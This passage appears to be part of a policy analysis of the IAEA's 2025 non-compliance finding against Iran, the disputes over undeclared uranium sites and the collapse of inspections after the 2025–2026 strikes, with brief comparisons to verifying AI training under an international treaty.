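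The 2015 nuclear deal required an answer to these suspicions. Iran agreed to a timetable of written explanations, meetings and visits, and the IAEA then issued its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), which concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued later. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, told the Board that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills (IAEA). Iran denied that any such programme had existed. The Board closed its consideration of the matter on 15 December 2015, although Iran and the agency still disagreed about what had happened.

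In early 2018 Israeli agents removed an archive on the former programme from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel's prime minister publicly presented parts of it that April. The IAEA (2018) responded by restating its 2015 assessment, but it then studied the new information and in 2019 began asking Iran about four undeclared places. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), the IAEA now holds the whole archive.

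### Four sites and a missing quantity of metal

The IAEA (2025) told the Board that inspectors found man-made uranium particles in samples taken at Turquzabad in 2019 and at Varamin and Marivan in 2020. They could not usefully sample the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had thoroughly cleared it in 2003 and 2004. In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025 as GOV/2025/25.

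The conclusions below come from Albright and colleagues, who favour a hard line on Iran but quote the assessment at length, and from the Board's later resolution. Iran's explanations come from the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), an 18-page reply that reached the IAEA three days after the assessment.

| Site | What the IAEA concluded in May 2025 | Iran's explanation |
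|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | In 2003 Iran drilled natural uranium metal there to make neutron sources, devices that start a bomb's chain reaction | The city took the land for a road, and the IAEA closed the matter in 2004 |
| Varamin | A pilot plant for converting uranium, in use from 1999 to 2003 | A works for extracting sodium sulphate; the uranium may be the result of sabotage |
| Marivan | Explosive tests in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems | Mining, and the disposal of faulty munitions |
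| Turquzabad | A store for nuclear material or contaminated equipment from the old programme, 2009–2018 | A commercial area of warehouses and scrap; sabotage is the most probable source |

The agency said the first three sites had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. It could not say where the items from Turquzabad had gone. It reported no credible indications that such a programme was still under way, a point that the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* called critical.

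Some of the traces have no clear origin. The Institute for Science and International Security reports in *The IAEA's Latest Iran NPT Safeguards Report* that some of the particles at Turquzabad were not natural uranium, and that their isotopes resembled those of particles inspectors had earlier traced to imported centrifuge parts. That could mean that someone had stored old centrifuge equipment there. Iran says the agency has no explanation for other particles enriched to as much as 18%.

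A separate question concerned the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran had made uranium metal in the 1990s. In 2011 inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium there than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared. A gap like this may simply be error. If σ is the standard uncertainty of the comparison, a common rule treats the gap as real only if

|declared − measured| > 2σ

Under this rule, a gap of 19.8 kilograms could be measurement error if σ is at least 9.9 kilograms, or about 3.7% of the declared total. An uncertainty that large is plausible for a mixture of metal and process waste, and the agency decided in 2014 that the gap was within the uncertainty. Iran later dissolved the material, which makes uranium easier to measure, and in 2022 inspectors again found a discrepancy.

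Iran sent corrected accounts in February 2024, and the agency considered the problem solved. Iran withdrew the correction in October, which reopened the discrepancy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Albright and colleagues put the undeclared metal from the laboratory's experiments at about 10 kilograms. That much natural uranium contains only about 70 grams of uranium-235, and a bomb needs many kilograms. The metal therefore matters mainly as evidence that Iran's declarations were false and that Iran had worked on parts of a weapon.

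### From "no credible explanation" to "non-compliance"

The Board voted on 12 June 2025. The text of its decision, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), reached a finding of non-compliance in four steps:

1. Inspectors had found man-made uranium at places where Iran had declared no nuclear material.
2. Iran had repeatedly failed to give "technically credible explanations" for it or to say where the material or contaminated equipment was now.
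3. The safeguards agreement obliges Iran to cooperate, so its "many failures" since 2019 to do so fully and on time constituted non-compliance.
4. The agency was also "not able to verify" that nobody had diverted nuclear material to weapons.

In the third step, the Board based its finding on Iran's conduct during the investigation, not on the weapons work of 2003 or the existence of a bomb programme in 2025. Iran could therefore be in breach even if the particles had an innocent origin, because it had to cooperate with the inspectors either way. The fourth step relies on Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, which lets the Board report a state to the Security Council when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, even if nobody has proved diversion. The article also requires the Board to first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

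Nineteen governors voted for the resolution, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it (Jones, 2025, *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*). Eleven abstained and two did not vote. The supporters had 86% of the votes cast but only 54% of the Board. The resolution postponed a report to the Security Council, although Albright and colleagues had urged an immediate referral.

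### Whether the matter ended in 2015

Iran argues that the Board settled the matter in 2015, and it quotes the Board's statement that that year's resolution "closes the Board's consideration of this item". The IAEA's own assessment at the time gives this argument some support. The agency wrote that it had found no indications of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond the activities Iran had later declared, and that any uranium available to the old weapons programme would have been within the margin of measurement error. In 2025 it concluded that undeclared uranium had passed through several sites. Iran had kept to the 2015 timetable expecting this to settle questions about its past activities, and it could fairly feel misled when the agency reached a harsher conclusion about the same years.

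But the Board closed an agenda item in 2015 based on the evidence it had at the time, and it did not promise to ignore new evidence. Iran still had a duty to declare its nuclear material. The IAEA had no samples from Varamin or Turquzabad in 2015, and if the agency's account is right, Iran kept storing undeclared items at Turquzabad until 2018. Most importantly, the non-compliance finding is about Iran's cooperation since 2019, which a 2015 decision could not have covered.

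Iran also complains that nine of the assessment's 22 pages dealt with four sites, two of which the agency no longer treated as outstanding. But the Board of Governors had asked about "past and present outstanding issues", which covers those two sites. Albright and colleagues report the agency's view that "no longer outstanding" does not mean "resolved". The distinction is logically defensible, because an inspector may run out of useful questions without believing the answers. It is still unhelpful to a state deciding whether to cooperate, which would like to know that answering a question will settle it.

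### Intelligence from Iran's enemies

Iran says the IAEA's main conclusions come entirely from documents supplied by Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran accuses Israel of sabotage and of killing Iranian nuclear scientists. It also says that the photographs of alleged neutron detectors at Marivan are forged, and that a single poor-quality satellite image cannot show that containers went from Varamin to Turquzabad.

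The agency says it assesses all information relevant to safeguards, whoever supplies it, and checks it against other sources. In 2011 it stressed that the material from different states agreed on technical details, people and dates. In 2015 it reported that Iran itself had confirmed a significant proportion of the information about the organisations involved.

Iran's objection carries more weight against some claims than others. IAEA inspectors swabbed surfaces at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and laboratories found uranium particles in the samples, so that finding would hold even if all the documents from Israel were forged. The claim that Varamin was a conversion plant rests partly on the particles and partly on documents and images. The claims about neutron sources and implosion tests depend much more on documents, and demolition has left inspectors little to compare them with. Outsiders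 have to trust the agency's judgement that these documents are authentic, because it has not published enough for them to check.

Inspectors could also test some of the intelligence. Israel publicly named Turquzabad as a secret nuclear warehouse in September 2018, and inspectors found uranium there the next year. This is good evidence that the tip was sound, unless the people who supplied it also planted the uranium. Even genuine documents from an enemy can mislead, because the enemy chooses which ones to hand over. A sensible rule is for inspectors to use hostile intelligence to decide where to look, but to base their conclusions as far as possible on what they find there. The IAEA followed this rule fairly well when it concluded that uranium was present, but less well when it concluded what the uranium was for.

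An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty if one government claimed that another was hiding a data centre. A referee who only recomputes declared training steps would avoid it, but could not rule on such a claim.

### Sabotage

Iran's explanation for the particles has changed. In 2019 Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, played down the traces at Turquzabad, saying that "particles can fly anywhere" and that a private company owned the warehouse (Institute for Science and International Security's *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*). In September 2023 Iran told the IAEA that it had exhausted its efforts to find the source, and that the lack of any other explanation would "reasonably imply" sabotage or another malicious act. On 28 May 2025, three days before the assessment appeared, Iran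 presented what it called traces of sabotage to the head of the IAEA's safeguards department. In its reply of 3 June, Iran added that the security services had recently found further clues.

Sabotage is physically possible, since it would require only a tiny amount of uranium, and a state able to remove an archive from Tehran could probably have scattered uranium dust in a warehouse yard. Iran also reasonably says that it could not have filmed any saboteurs, because it installed cameras at Turquzabad only after the media had reported on the site.

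The sabotage theory must also explain satellite images that show containers moving in and out of Turquzabad between 2010 and 2018. In addition, the IAEA reported particles with the same signature at Turquzabad and at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, whose material had been under agency seal since 2003. A saboteur would have needed uranium that matched the sealed material. Iran replies that the agency never gave it any information about this match, so the agency should publish the comparison or at least allow a joint technical review.

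Iran's treatment of the sites makes sabotage harder to believe. A government that suspected foreign agents of contaminating its land would have had good reason to preserve the evidence. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), a statement by the resolution's sponsors, reports that several sites were instead cleared, with whole buildings demolished, even after the agency had asked Iran to preserve them. Iran gives an ordinary reason in each case. It says that scrap collectors tore down the abandoned building at Marivan, that a landlord wanted the ground at Turquzabad altered before a tenant left, and that the changes at Varamin affected one building due for a new use. Any one of these explanations could be true, but it is much less likely that unconnected accidents removed evidence from several sites that inspectors wanted to see.

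On the public evidence, sabotage remains a possibility that Iran reached mainly by ruling out other causes. It would become a serious explanation if Iran handed over the investigators' file, named the people involved and let laboratories compare the particles with possible sources.

### No evidence of diversion

Reza Najafi (2025), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told the Board on the day of the vote that the assessment had "reaffirmed the absence of any evidence of Non-compliance or diversion". The claim about diversion is largely right. The IAEA had not reported that Iran had moved nuclear material into a weapon, and it had concluded that the nuclear material Iran did declare remained in peaceful activities in 2024. Iran points out that it received 493 of the 682 inspections the agency carried out in 2024 in the 32 countries without an additional protocol in force. An additional protocol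 is an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

These facts do not refute the Board's claim. The agency has to verify that a state's declarations are correct (the listed material is where it should be) and complete (nothing is missing from the list). Hundreds of visits to declared plants are good evidence that the declarations are correct, but they reveal little about a warehouse that was never on the list. The agency wrote that it could not tell whether the uranium from the undeclared sites had been used up, had become mixed with declared material or was still outside safeguards. The Board claimed only that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, which can be true even if there is no evidence of diversion.

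Iran also argues, correctly, that the treaty sets no limit on enrichment and that its uranium enriched to 60% was under inspection at the time. The governors expressed concern about this stockpile but did not base their finding on it.

### Whether the vote was political

Najafi called the resolution politically motivated and said the weak support for it in the vote showed why governments should keep politics out of technical questions. In its written reply, Iran had argued that the sponsors had poor standing to accuse anyone, because the United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018 and Britain, France and Germany had, in Iran's view, failed to meet their commitments under it.

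The sponsors answered that Iran's legal duty to cooperate could not depend on "separate political considerations", that the Board had given it six years to reply, and that the facts were clear. They presented the delay in reporting to the Security Council as a final opportunity for Iran. A US official told Axios that the delay was meant to keep a negotiated solution possible (*Iran vows new nuclear steps in response to IAEA censure*). American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman three days later.

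The timing of the Board's non-compliance finding was certainly a political choice. The Board had passed five resolutions on the undeclared sites between June 2020 and November 2024 without formally finding Iran in non-compliance, although Iran's refusal to explain the particles changed little over that period. The safeguards agreement does not say how many unanswered questions amount to a breach. The agency's own legal adviser was cautious about the term in 2009, saying that Iran's refusal to supply early design information for new reactors was inconsistent with its obligations, but that it was difficult to conclude that the refusal "in itself" constituted non-compliance.

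But a political motive does not make the finding wrong. By June 2025, the Board had a full assessment, and Iran had withdrawn accounts that had once settled one of the questions. This gave the governors adequate grounds to act, though several also had diplomatic reasons for acting that week. Soldier of the Pen (2025), a blog by a long-standing member of the IAEA's safeguards staff, calls Iran's attack on the safeguards department unjustified but admits that some of Iran's points "ring true".

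### The inspectors' report and the Board's vote

Iran's objections are mostly about facts. It denies that Varamin was a uranium plant, that intact containers left Turquzabad and that any metal is missing from the laboratory. It also objects to procedure, saying that the agency published several allegations without first putting them to Iran, including those about the neutron sources and about cylinders of uranium gas at Varamin. If so, the agency made a mistake, because an accused state should see a technical claim before it appears in a report that may lead to sanctions. The agency would have lost little by waiting a few weeks for a reply.

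Some of the agency's claims were less new than Iran suggests. In its reply, Iran treats the allegation about a disc of uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian as a surprise, but the Institute for Science and International Security had described the agency's questions about the disc in an earlier analysis. Iran also says that the agency had never before mentioned a structured programme, although the agency's November 2011 report used almost the same phrase. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors were planning to ask.

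Laboratory tests could not settle Iran's objections to the vote, which concern law and motive. A third party might rule on whether six years of poor answers breach a duty to cooperate, but it could not decide when the governors should declare a breach. Iran tends to mix its objections to the vote with its objections to the findings. Najafi dismissed the resolution because the assessment had found no diversion, nine days after his own mission had called the same assessment biased and its sources fabricated. A government may accept one part of a report and reject another, but Iran has not explained why the parts that help its case are reliable and the others are not.

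### Who has to prove what

No state can prove that it has no uranium hidden anywhere in its territory, so every state would fail a rule that required such proof. The safeguards system instead divides the burden between the agency and the state. The agency's duty to check that Iran's declarations are complete follows from Article 2 of Iran's agreement, as the Board has confirmed since 1992. To raise a specific suspicion, inspectors need positive evidence, such as particles at a place with no declared nuclear work. The state then has to explain that evidence, because it controls the site, the records and the people who worked there. Inspectors can ask for this explanation without first proving a violation, just as an auditor can ask about an unrecorded payment without first proving fraud.

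Requiring a state to explain uranium particles found on its territory is fair as long as it can realistically find the answer. The requirement would be harsh if saboteurs really did plant the particles, because an innocent Iran might then be unable to explain them. But Iran could still have left the buildings standing, kept the containers and given inspectors all its records, and the Board found it in breach mainly for failures of that kind.

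The resolution required Iran to explain the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, say where the material or equipment now was, supply the relevant documents, and allow access and sampling. At Turquzabad, the best evidence would have been the containers, or disposal records and workers' testimony that led inspectors to the remains. If Varamin had been a sodium sulphate works, invoices, production records and former employees could have shown it, although inspectors found no trace of the chemical. For the missing metal, Iran needed to give a corrected account that it was prepared to stand by.

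Iran had reason to think the agency would accept such answers. In 2023 the agency stopped treating Marivan as outstanding after Iran gave it a "possible explanation", which is well short of proof. That year it also settled a question about particles enriched to 83.7% at the Fordow plant, which Iran had blamed on unintended fluctuations (Institute for Science and International Security's *The IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2023)). These cases are evidence against the claim that nothing would have satisfied the inspectors.

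Iran may have had a political reason not to answer fully. If the agency is right about Varamin and Turquzabad, the only technically credible explanation is that Iran had run a secret weapons programme and kept some of its equipment, which it had denied for two decades. The Board did not offer immunity for a truthful account when it made its demands, so an admission could have brought the sanctions Iran wanted to avoid.

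Evidence has become harder to collect since Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and inspectors lost most of their access. In a letter of 7 June 2026, Iran said it had cooperated fully on the outstanding questions and that there was "no reason for the Agency to continue further scrutinizing the alleged issues". Three days later the Board adopted another resolution, which recalled the finding of non-compliance and left it in place (IAEA, 2026).

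## How Iran's cooperation with inspectors broke down after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared uranium. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The sequence suggests that even a government that trusts a referee's accuracy may refuse inspection if it fears that an adverse finding will give an enemy an excuse to attack, or that inspectors' data will help the enemy choose targets. This difficulty did not arise in the Douma dispute.

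### From the Board's vote to the Cairo agreement

On the day of the vote, Iran told the agency that it had a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked to see it immediately, and Iran agreed, according to an IAEA report of February 2026. Inspectors were due there on 13 June but cancelled when Israel's attack began, and they have never seen the plant. Israel's strikes continued until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attack began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

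On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, and at the end of July it reminded Iran that a check was already overdue.

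Some cooperation resumed in late August, when inspectors went back to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would work after the attacks, which Grossi called "an important step in the right direction" (World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*). The agreement covered every declared facility, including the bombed ones, and Iran agreed to report on the nuclear material in them.

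That report never came. By 12 November, the agency was saying that Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). Inspectors did make ten visits to undamaged facilities in October and November, which Russia credited to the agreement.

### The return of UN sanctions

The Security Council had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal in Resolution 2231, which included a procedure called snapback. Any participant in the deal could complain that another was seriously failing to carry it out. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions on Iran from returning.

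Britain, France and Germany used the UN "snapback" mechanism, and six Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into effect on 28 September 2025. The resolutions require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, reprocessing and work on heavy water, and they require the IAEA to verify the suspension.

Russia argued in its IAEA delegation's *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025) that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback by violating Resolution 2231 themselves. Iran called measures based on snapback "null and void". Eghtesad Online's *Iran, China, Russia Reject Western Resolution at IAEA Board Meeting* (2026) reported a joint statement the following June in which Iran, Russia and China said that snapback had no legal effect and that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards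 Agreement in Iran* (2026) gives the Western reply that the restored provisions are "a clear, legal and operational reality".

The argument about expiry depends on the argument about European conduct, because a valid snapback would have restored the old resolutions three weeks before Resolution 2231 ran out. The argument about conduct is more serious, since lawyers sometimes hold that a party cannot enforce an agreement it has broken. But Resolution 2231 did not require a state to have kept the agreement before using snapback, and no court has ruled on the question. The IAEA's Board treats the six resolutions as binding and has told Grossi to report on them, but Russia and China do not accept that they are binding. A treaty on AI training could copy the reversed veto to bring a penalty into force, but could not make an unwilling great power apply it.

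### The November resolution and the second war

On 20 November 2025 the Board passed a resolution demanding that Iran fully apply its safeguards agreement and account for its enriched uranium. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day, and Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation with the agency. Russia had warned the Board that the resolution's sponsors seemed to be provoking Tehran into a harsh response.

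The resolution did less damage than this suggests. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites in the ten weeks since the Cairo agreement, so they had little access there to lose. Inspections continued at the undamaged sites. Inspectors had visited seven of the 13 undamaged facilities before the vote, although Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that they had visited all of them. By late February 2026 they had visited all but one, an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material.

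The second war ended most of this access. On 17 and 26 February 2026 Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva, and technical discussions were due to start in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency again stopped its inspections. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

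Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June. A week later, the Board again demanded access and information, the same day the United States launched new airstrikes on Iran (Stephanie Liechtenstein, Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites*, 2026). Later that month, an interim deal between Washington and Tehran seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) called inspections a key component of the deal. But Tehran insisted that the most important sites would stay closed until a final agreement (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*).

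No final agreement followed. The United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the week of 9 September, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto new sanctions. At the Council's meeting on 27 October, Grossi called access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

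### The votes and the joint position of Iran, Russia and China

| Board resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025: non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025: full application of safeguards | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026: access and information | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026: report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against all four, and Niger joined them in the last three. In September, Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

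The Board's membership changes once a year, after the General Conference in September, so the last three votes came from the same 35 states. Between November 2025 and September 2026, a net four governments moved from abstaining to voting against Iran. This gives some support to the view that findings influence governments other than the accused, but these governments may have been responding to American pressure or to Iran's missile fire at other countries in the region. The shift is still notable because one of the resolutions' sponsors was bombing Iran at the time.

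### What inspectors can and cannot verify

Inspectors have visited only one nuclear facility in Iran, Bushehr, since the second war began. Their most recent reported inspection there was on 12–15 September 2026.

| Item | What inspectors know | What they cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | How much remains, in what form and where |
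| Seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material | Damage and later activity that satellites can see | The condition of the plants and the material |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran declared it in June 2025 and later said it had come under attack | Its exact location, and whether it holds uranium or is operating |
| Centrifuges | Little; the workshops have been closed to inspectors since February 2021 | How many Iran has or is making |
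| Undamaged facilities other than Bushehr | Inspectors visited all but one between October 2025 and February 2026 | What has happened there since |
| Bushehr power plant | Inspectors visited in June and September 2026 | The agency can do its normal work here |

The 60% uranium is the greatest worry because it is a short technical step from the 90% considered weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms and estimated the remaining eight from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records, so the figure was reliable in June 2025. The agency aims to check this material every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months, and the figure may no longer be accurate.

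The agency calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge, and reopening the sites would not fully repair it. Grossi has said that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. On that basis, a tenth of it, or about 44 kilograms, would be enough for about one bomb. If inspectors returned and could not find that much, they would have to decide whether the bombing had scattered or buried the uranium or whether Iran had moved it. In February 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The vehicles could have been removing uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else.

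### Did the finding cause the attack?

Iran's mission in Vienna asks how anyone can trust an agency "instrumentalised by warmongers", according to Dawn's *Iran vows to protect 'inalienable rights' of pursuing nuclear activities* (2026). The timing of both wars raises suspicion, because Israel attacked one day after the Board's vote in June 2025 and the second war began one day after the agency completed its February 2026 report.

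But Israel began preparing long before the finding. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on the first day of the strikes that he had ordered the operation in November 2024 and originally planned it for April 2025, both before the agency delivered its assessment of the undeclared sites. If his account is true, the finding cannot have caused the decision to prepare an attack. He had an interest in presenting the operation as long considered, but Israel could not have planned a 12-day air campaign overnight.

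The vote may have affected which day Israel attacked, since Israel knew when the Board would meet and could have waited for the result. But diplomacy could also explain the timing. President Trump's 60-day deadline for a nuclear deal had just run out, and talks were planned in Oman days later. The February attack also interrupted negotiations, and it did not follow a new Board vote. The timing of both attacks fits stalled or unwelcome diplomacy at least as well as it fits IAEA findings.

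The finding did not make the attack legal either. The Board had no power to authorise force, and in June 2025 it put off even a report to the Security Council. On the day Israel attacked, Grossi cited General Conference resolutions under which an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and the agency's Statute. Russia complains that the agency never clearly condemned the strikes. Grossi stated the rule but did not explicitly apply it to Israel or the United States.

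The agency's work helped the attackers politically. Netanyahu justified the strikes by saying that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, a figure close to what the inspectors' measurements implied. A formal finding of non-compliance probably also made other governments slower to defend Iran. This is a real disadvantage of being inspected, even if the inspectors acted in good faith and the attack would have happened anyway.

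Iran closed the bombed sites to inspectors after June 2025, but that did not protect it either. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months later. Enemies may assume the worst when they cannot learn where the uranium is.

### Leaks and the misuse of inspection data

In November 2026 Iran wrote to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme. It stressed that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit the information inspectors collect, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because safeguards give the agency design information, inventories and contact with staff, all of which an attacker would want. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping.

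There is little public evidence that this happened in Iran. The world had known about the large plants at Natanz and Fordow for well over a decade, so Israel and the United States did not need inspectors to find them. Iran says its new plant at Isfahan came under attack, but the agency never learned that plant's exact location. If Iran is right, the attackers must have found the plant some other way or hit it while bombing a larger site.

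The reward offer might mean that Washington is not getting what it wants from the agency's files, or only that the files are out of date. Outsiders still cannot rule out that inspectors' knowledge of the inside of the plants helped someone choose where to drop a bomb. A convincing case for a leak would identify a fact that only the agency and Iran knew and show that the attackers had used it. Iran has not publicly made such a case.

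### Whether safeguards continue under attack

*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025) contains Iran's fullest argument for keeping the bombed sites closed. Najafi said the damaged sites were probably contaminated inside, and that the threat of further strikes made them unsafe even for Iranian technicians. He argued that inspection requires a minimum of physical security, and that without it Iran's duties had become "legally impossible and materially impracticable". He added that no state had ever attacked safeguarded facilities containing nuclear material in this way, so there was no precedent to follow, and that the IAEA itself had withdrawn its inspectors.

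A year later, Iran added that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Trump kept threatening its nuclear facilities. It promised to resume meeting all its obligations once conditions allowed. President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

Grossi replied in a letter of 3 February 2026 that Iran could not make the cooperation its agreement requires conditional on removing "perceived threats". The four Western governments say that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out, and that safeguards duties are not negotiable. The agency says it is ready to return at short notice.

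Iran's case is strong for the immediate aftermath of the attacks. It could not reasonably have been expected to escort inspectors through a collapsed enrichment hall in July 2025, and the threat of new strikes was real. Grossi's letter called that threat "perceived", but the second war began 25 days later. The United States also cannot easily insist on the rights of inspectors whose work its own attacks have twice interrupted.

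However, the danger at the sites does not explain why Iran has withheld written information. Its agreement requires a report on the affected material "without delay", and Iran could report what was there on the day of the attack without sending anyone into the sites. In February 2026, the agency offered to examine the design information for the Isfahan plant at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, but Iran has not accepted.

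Secrecy is a better explanation, because an honest report on the uranium might reveal its location to Iran's enemies, who have said they want to destroy the country's ability to enrich. Iran would behave in much the same way whether it was hiding the material from bombers, inspectors or both. The agency can therefore neither treat Iran's silence as proof of diversion nor certify that the uranium is still in peaceful use.

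Esmaeil Baghaei, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, says the attacks caused Iran's alleged non-compliance. He is wrong about the June 2025 finding, which came before the first strike, but partly right about the loss of access afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but Iran has not done so. While Iran remains a member, the IAEA has the better legal argument that Iran's duties continue, though the IAEA may have to accept slower and more limited ways of carrying them out.

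### The risk of exposing AI sites

The same fear could arise over AI, although this is an inference from a nuclear case. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling and are visible from space. An inspector would also see what satellites cannot, such as which building holds the training cluster, how many chips it contains, how the power reaches it and who runs it. A rival could use these details to plan sabotage or an airstrike. Deeper access might also expose the model's parameters, which a thief can copy without the owner noticing, whereas stolen uranium leaves a gap in the inventory.

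The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each has less reason than Iran to expect bombing and more reason to worry about theft and sabotage. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would increase that worry, because each side would give its rival a list of potential targets under an agreement in which violators could face military strikes.

Refereed delegation would reveal much less about potential targets. A commitment does not show where the computer is, and the referee could recompute a disputed step in another country. But it would not help to find an undeclared data centre, and the IAEA's trouble with the Isfahan plant shows how hard it can be to find a site even when inspectors know it exists. A treaty that gives a rival less information about potential targets can also provide less information about hidden training runs.

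Interruptions to inspections would also matter more for AI training than for uranium. If inspectors return to Iran, they can at least weigh the uranium that is left. If they lost sight of a data centre for three months, its owner could train a model, copy it elsewhere and leave the chips as they were. To reduce this risk, the monitoring equipment could keep producing commitments during a crisis without inspectors on site, and the state could reveal the underlying data later. That would work only if the equipment survived. According to Russia's delegation, the strikes on Iran destroyed IAEA equipment along with the plants.

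Negotiators could also add a promise not to attack inspected sites during a dispute. Such a promise might reassure a government that already had other ways to deter an attack. Iran had little else to rely on, and the 1985 and 1990 General Conference resolutions that Grossi cited did not protect its facilities.

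## Findings that states accepted, and findings that accusers rejected

The disputes over Douma and Iran are famous partly because the accused governments fought the findings. A state that corrects its accounts after an inspection rarely makes the news, so the well-known cases make rejection look more common than it is. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, complained that clear violations in South Korea and Egypt drew little attention after the revelations about Iran in 2003. The famous cases also obscure the fact that accusers sometimes reject findings. Twice since 2003, the United States has acted against a government after IAEA inspectors had reported in that government's favour.

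### How often routine findings cause disputes

Every year the IAEA publishes its conclusions about the states it inspects. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority summarises the results for 2025 in *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026). The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year.

| States | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|
| 75 | All nuclear material was in peaceful use |
| 95 | Declared material was in peaceful use |
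| 5 nuclear-weapon states | Material under safeguards at selected facilities was in peaceful use, or the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows |
| 3 with agreements limited to particular items | The items under safeguards were in peaceful use |
| 1 (Iran) | Declared material was in peaceful use at facilities that the June 2025 attacks had not affected; no conclusion for some of the others |
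| 11 | No conclusion |

Iran is the only one of the 190 states for which a dispute left a gap in the agency's conclusions. The 11 states without a conclusion have little or no nuclear material and still use a protocol from 1974 that gives the agency too little information to judge. The IAEA counted 15 such states a year earlier. The count excludes North Korea, which does not let inspectors in. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency made nearly 3,000 field checks and collected almost 1,000 samples in 2025 to reach its conclusions.

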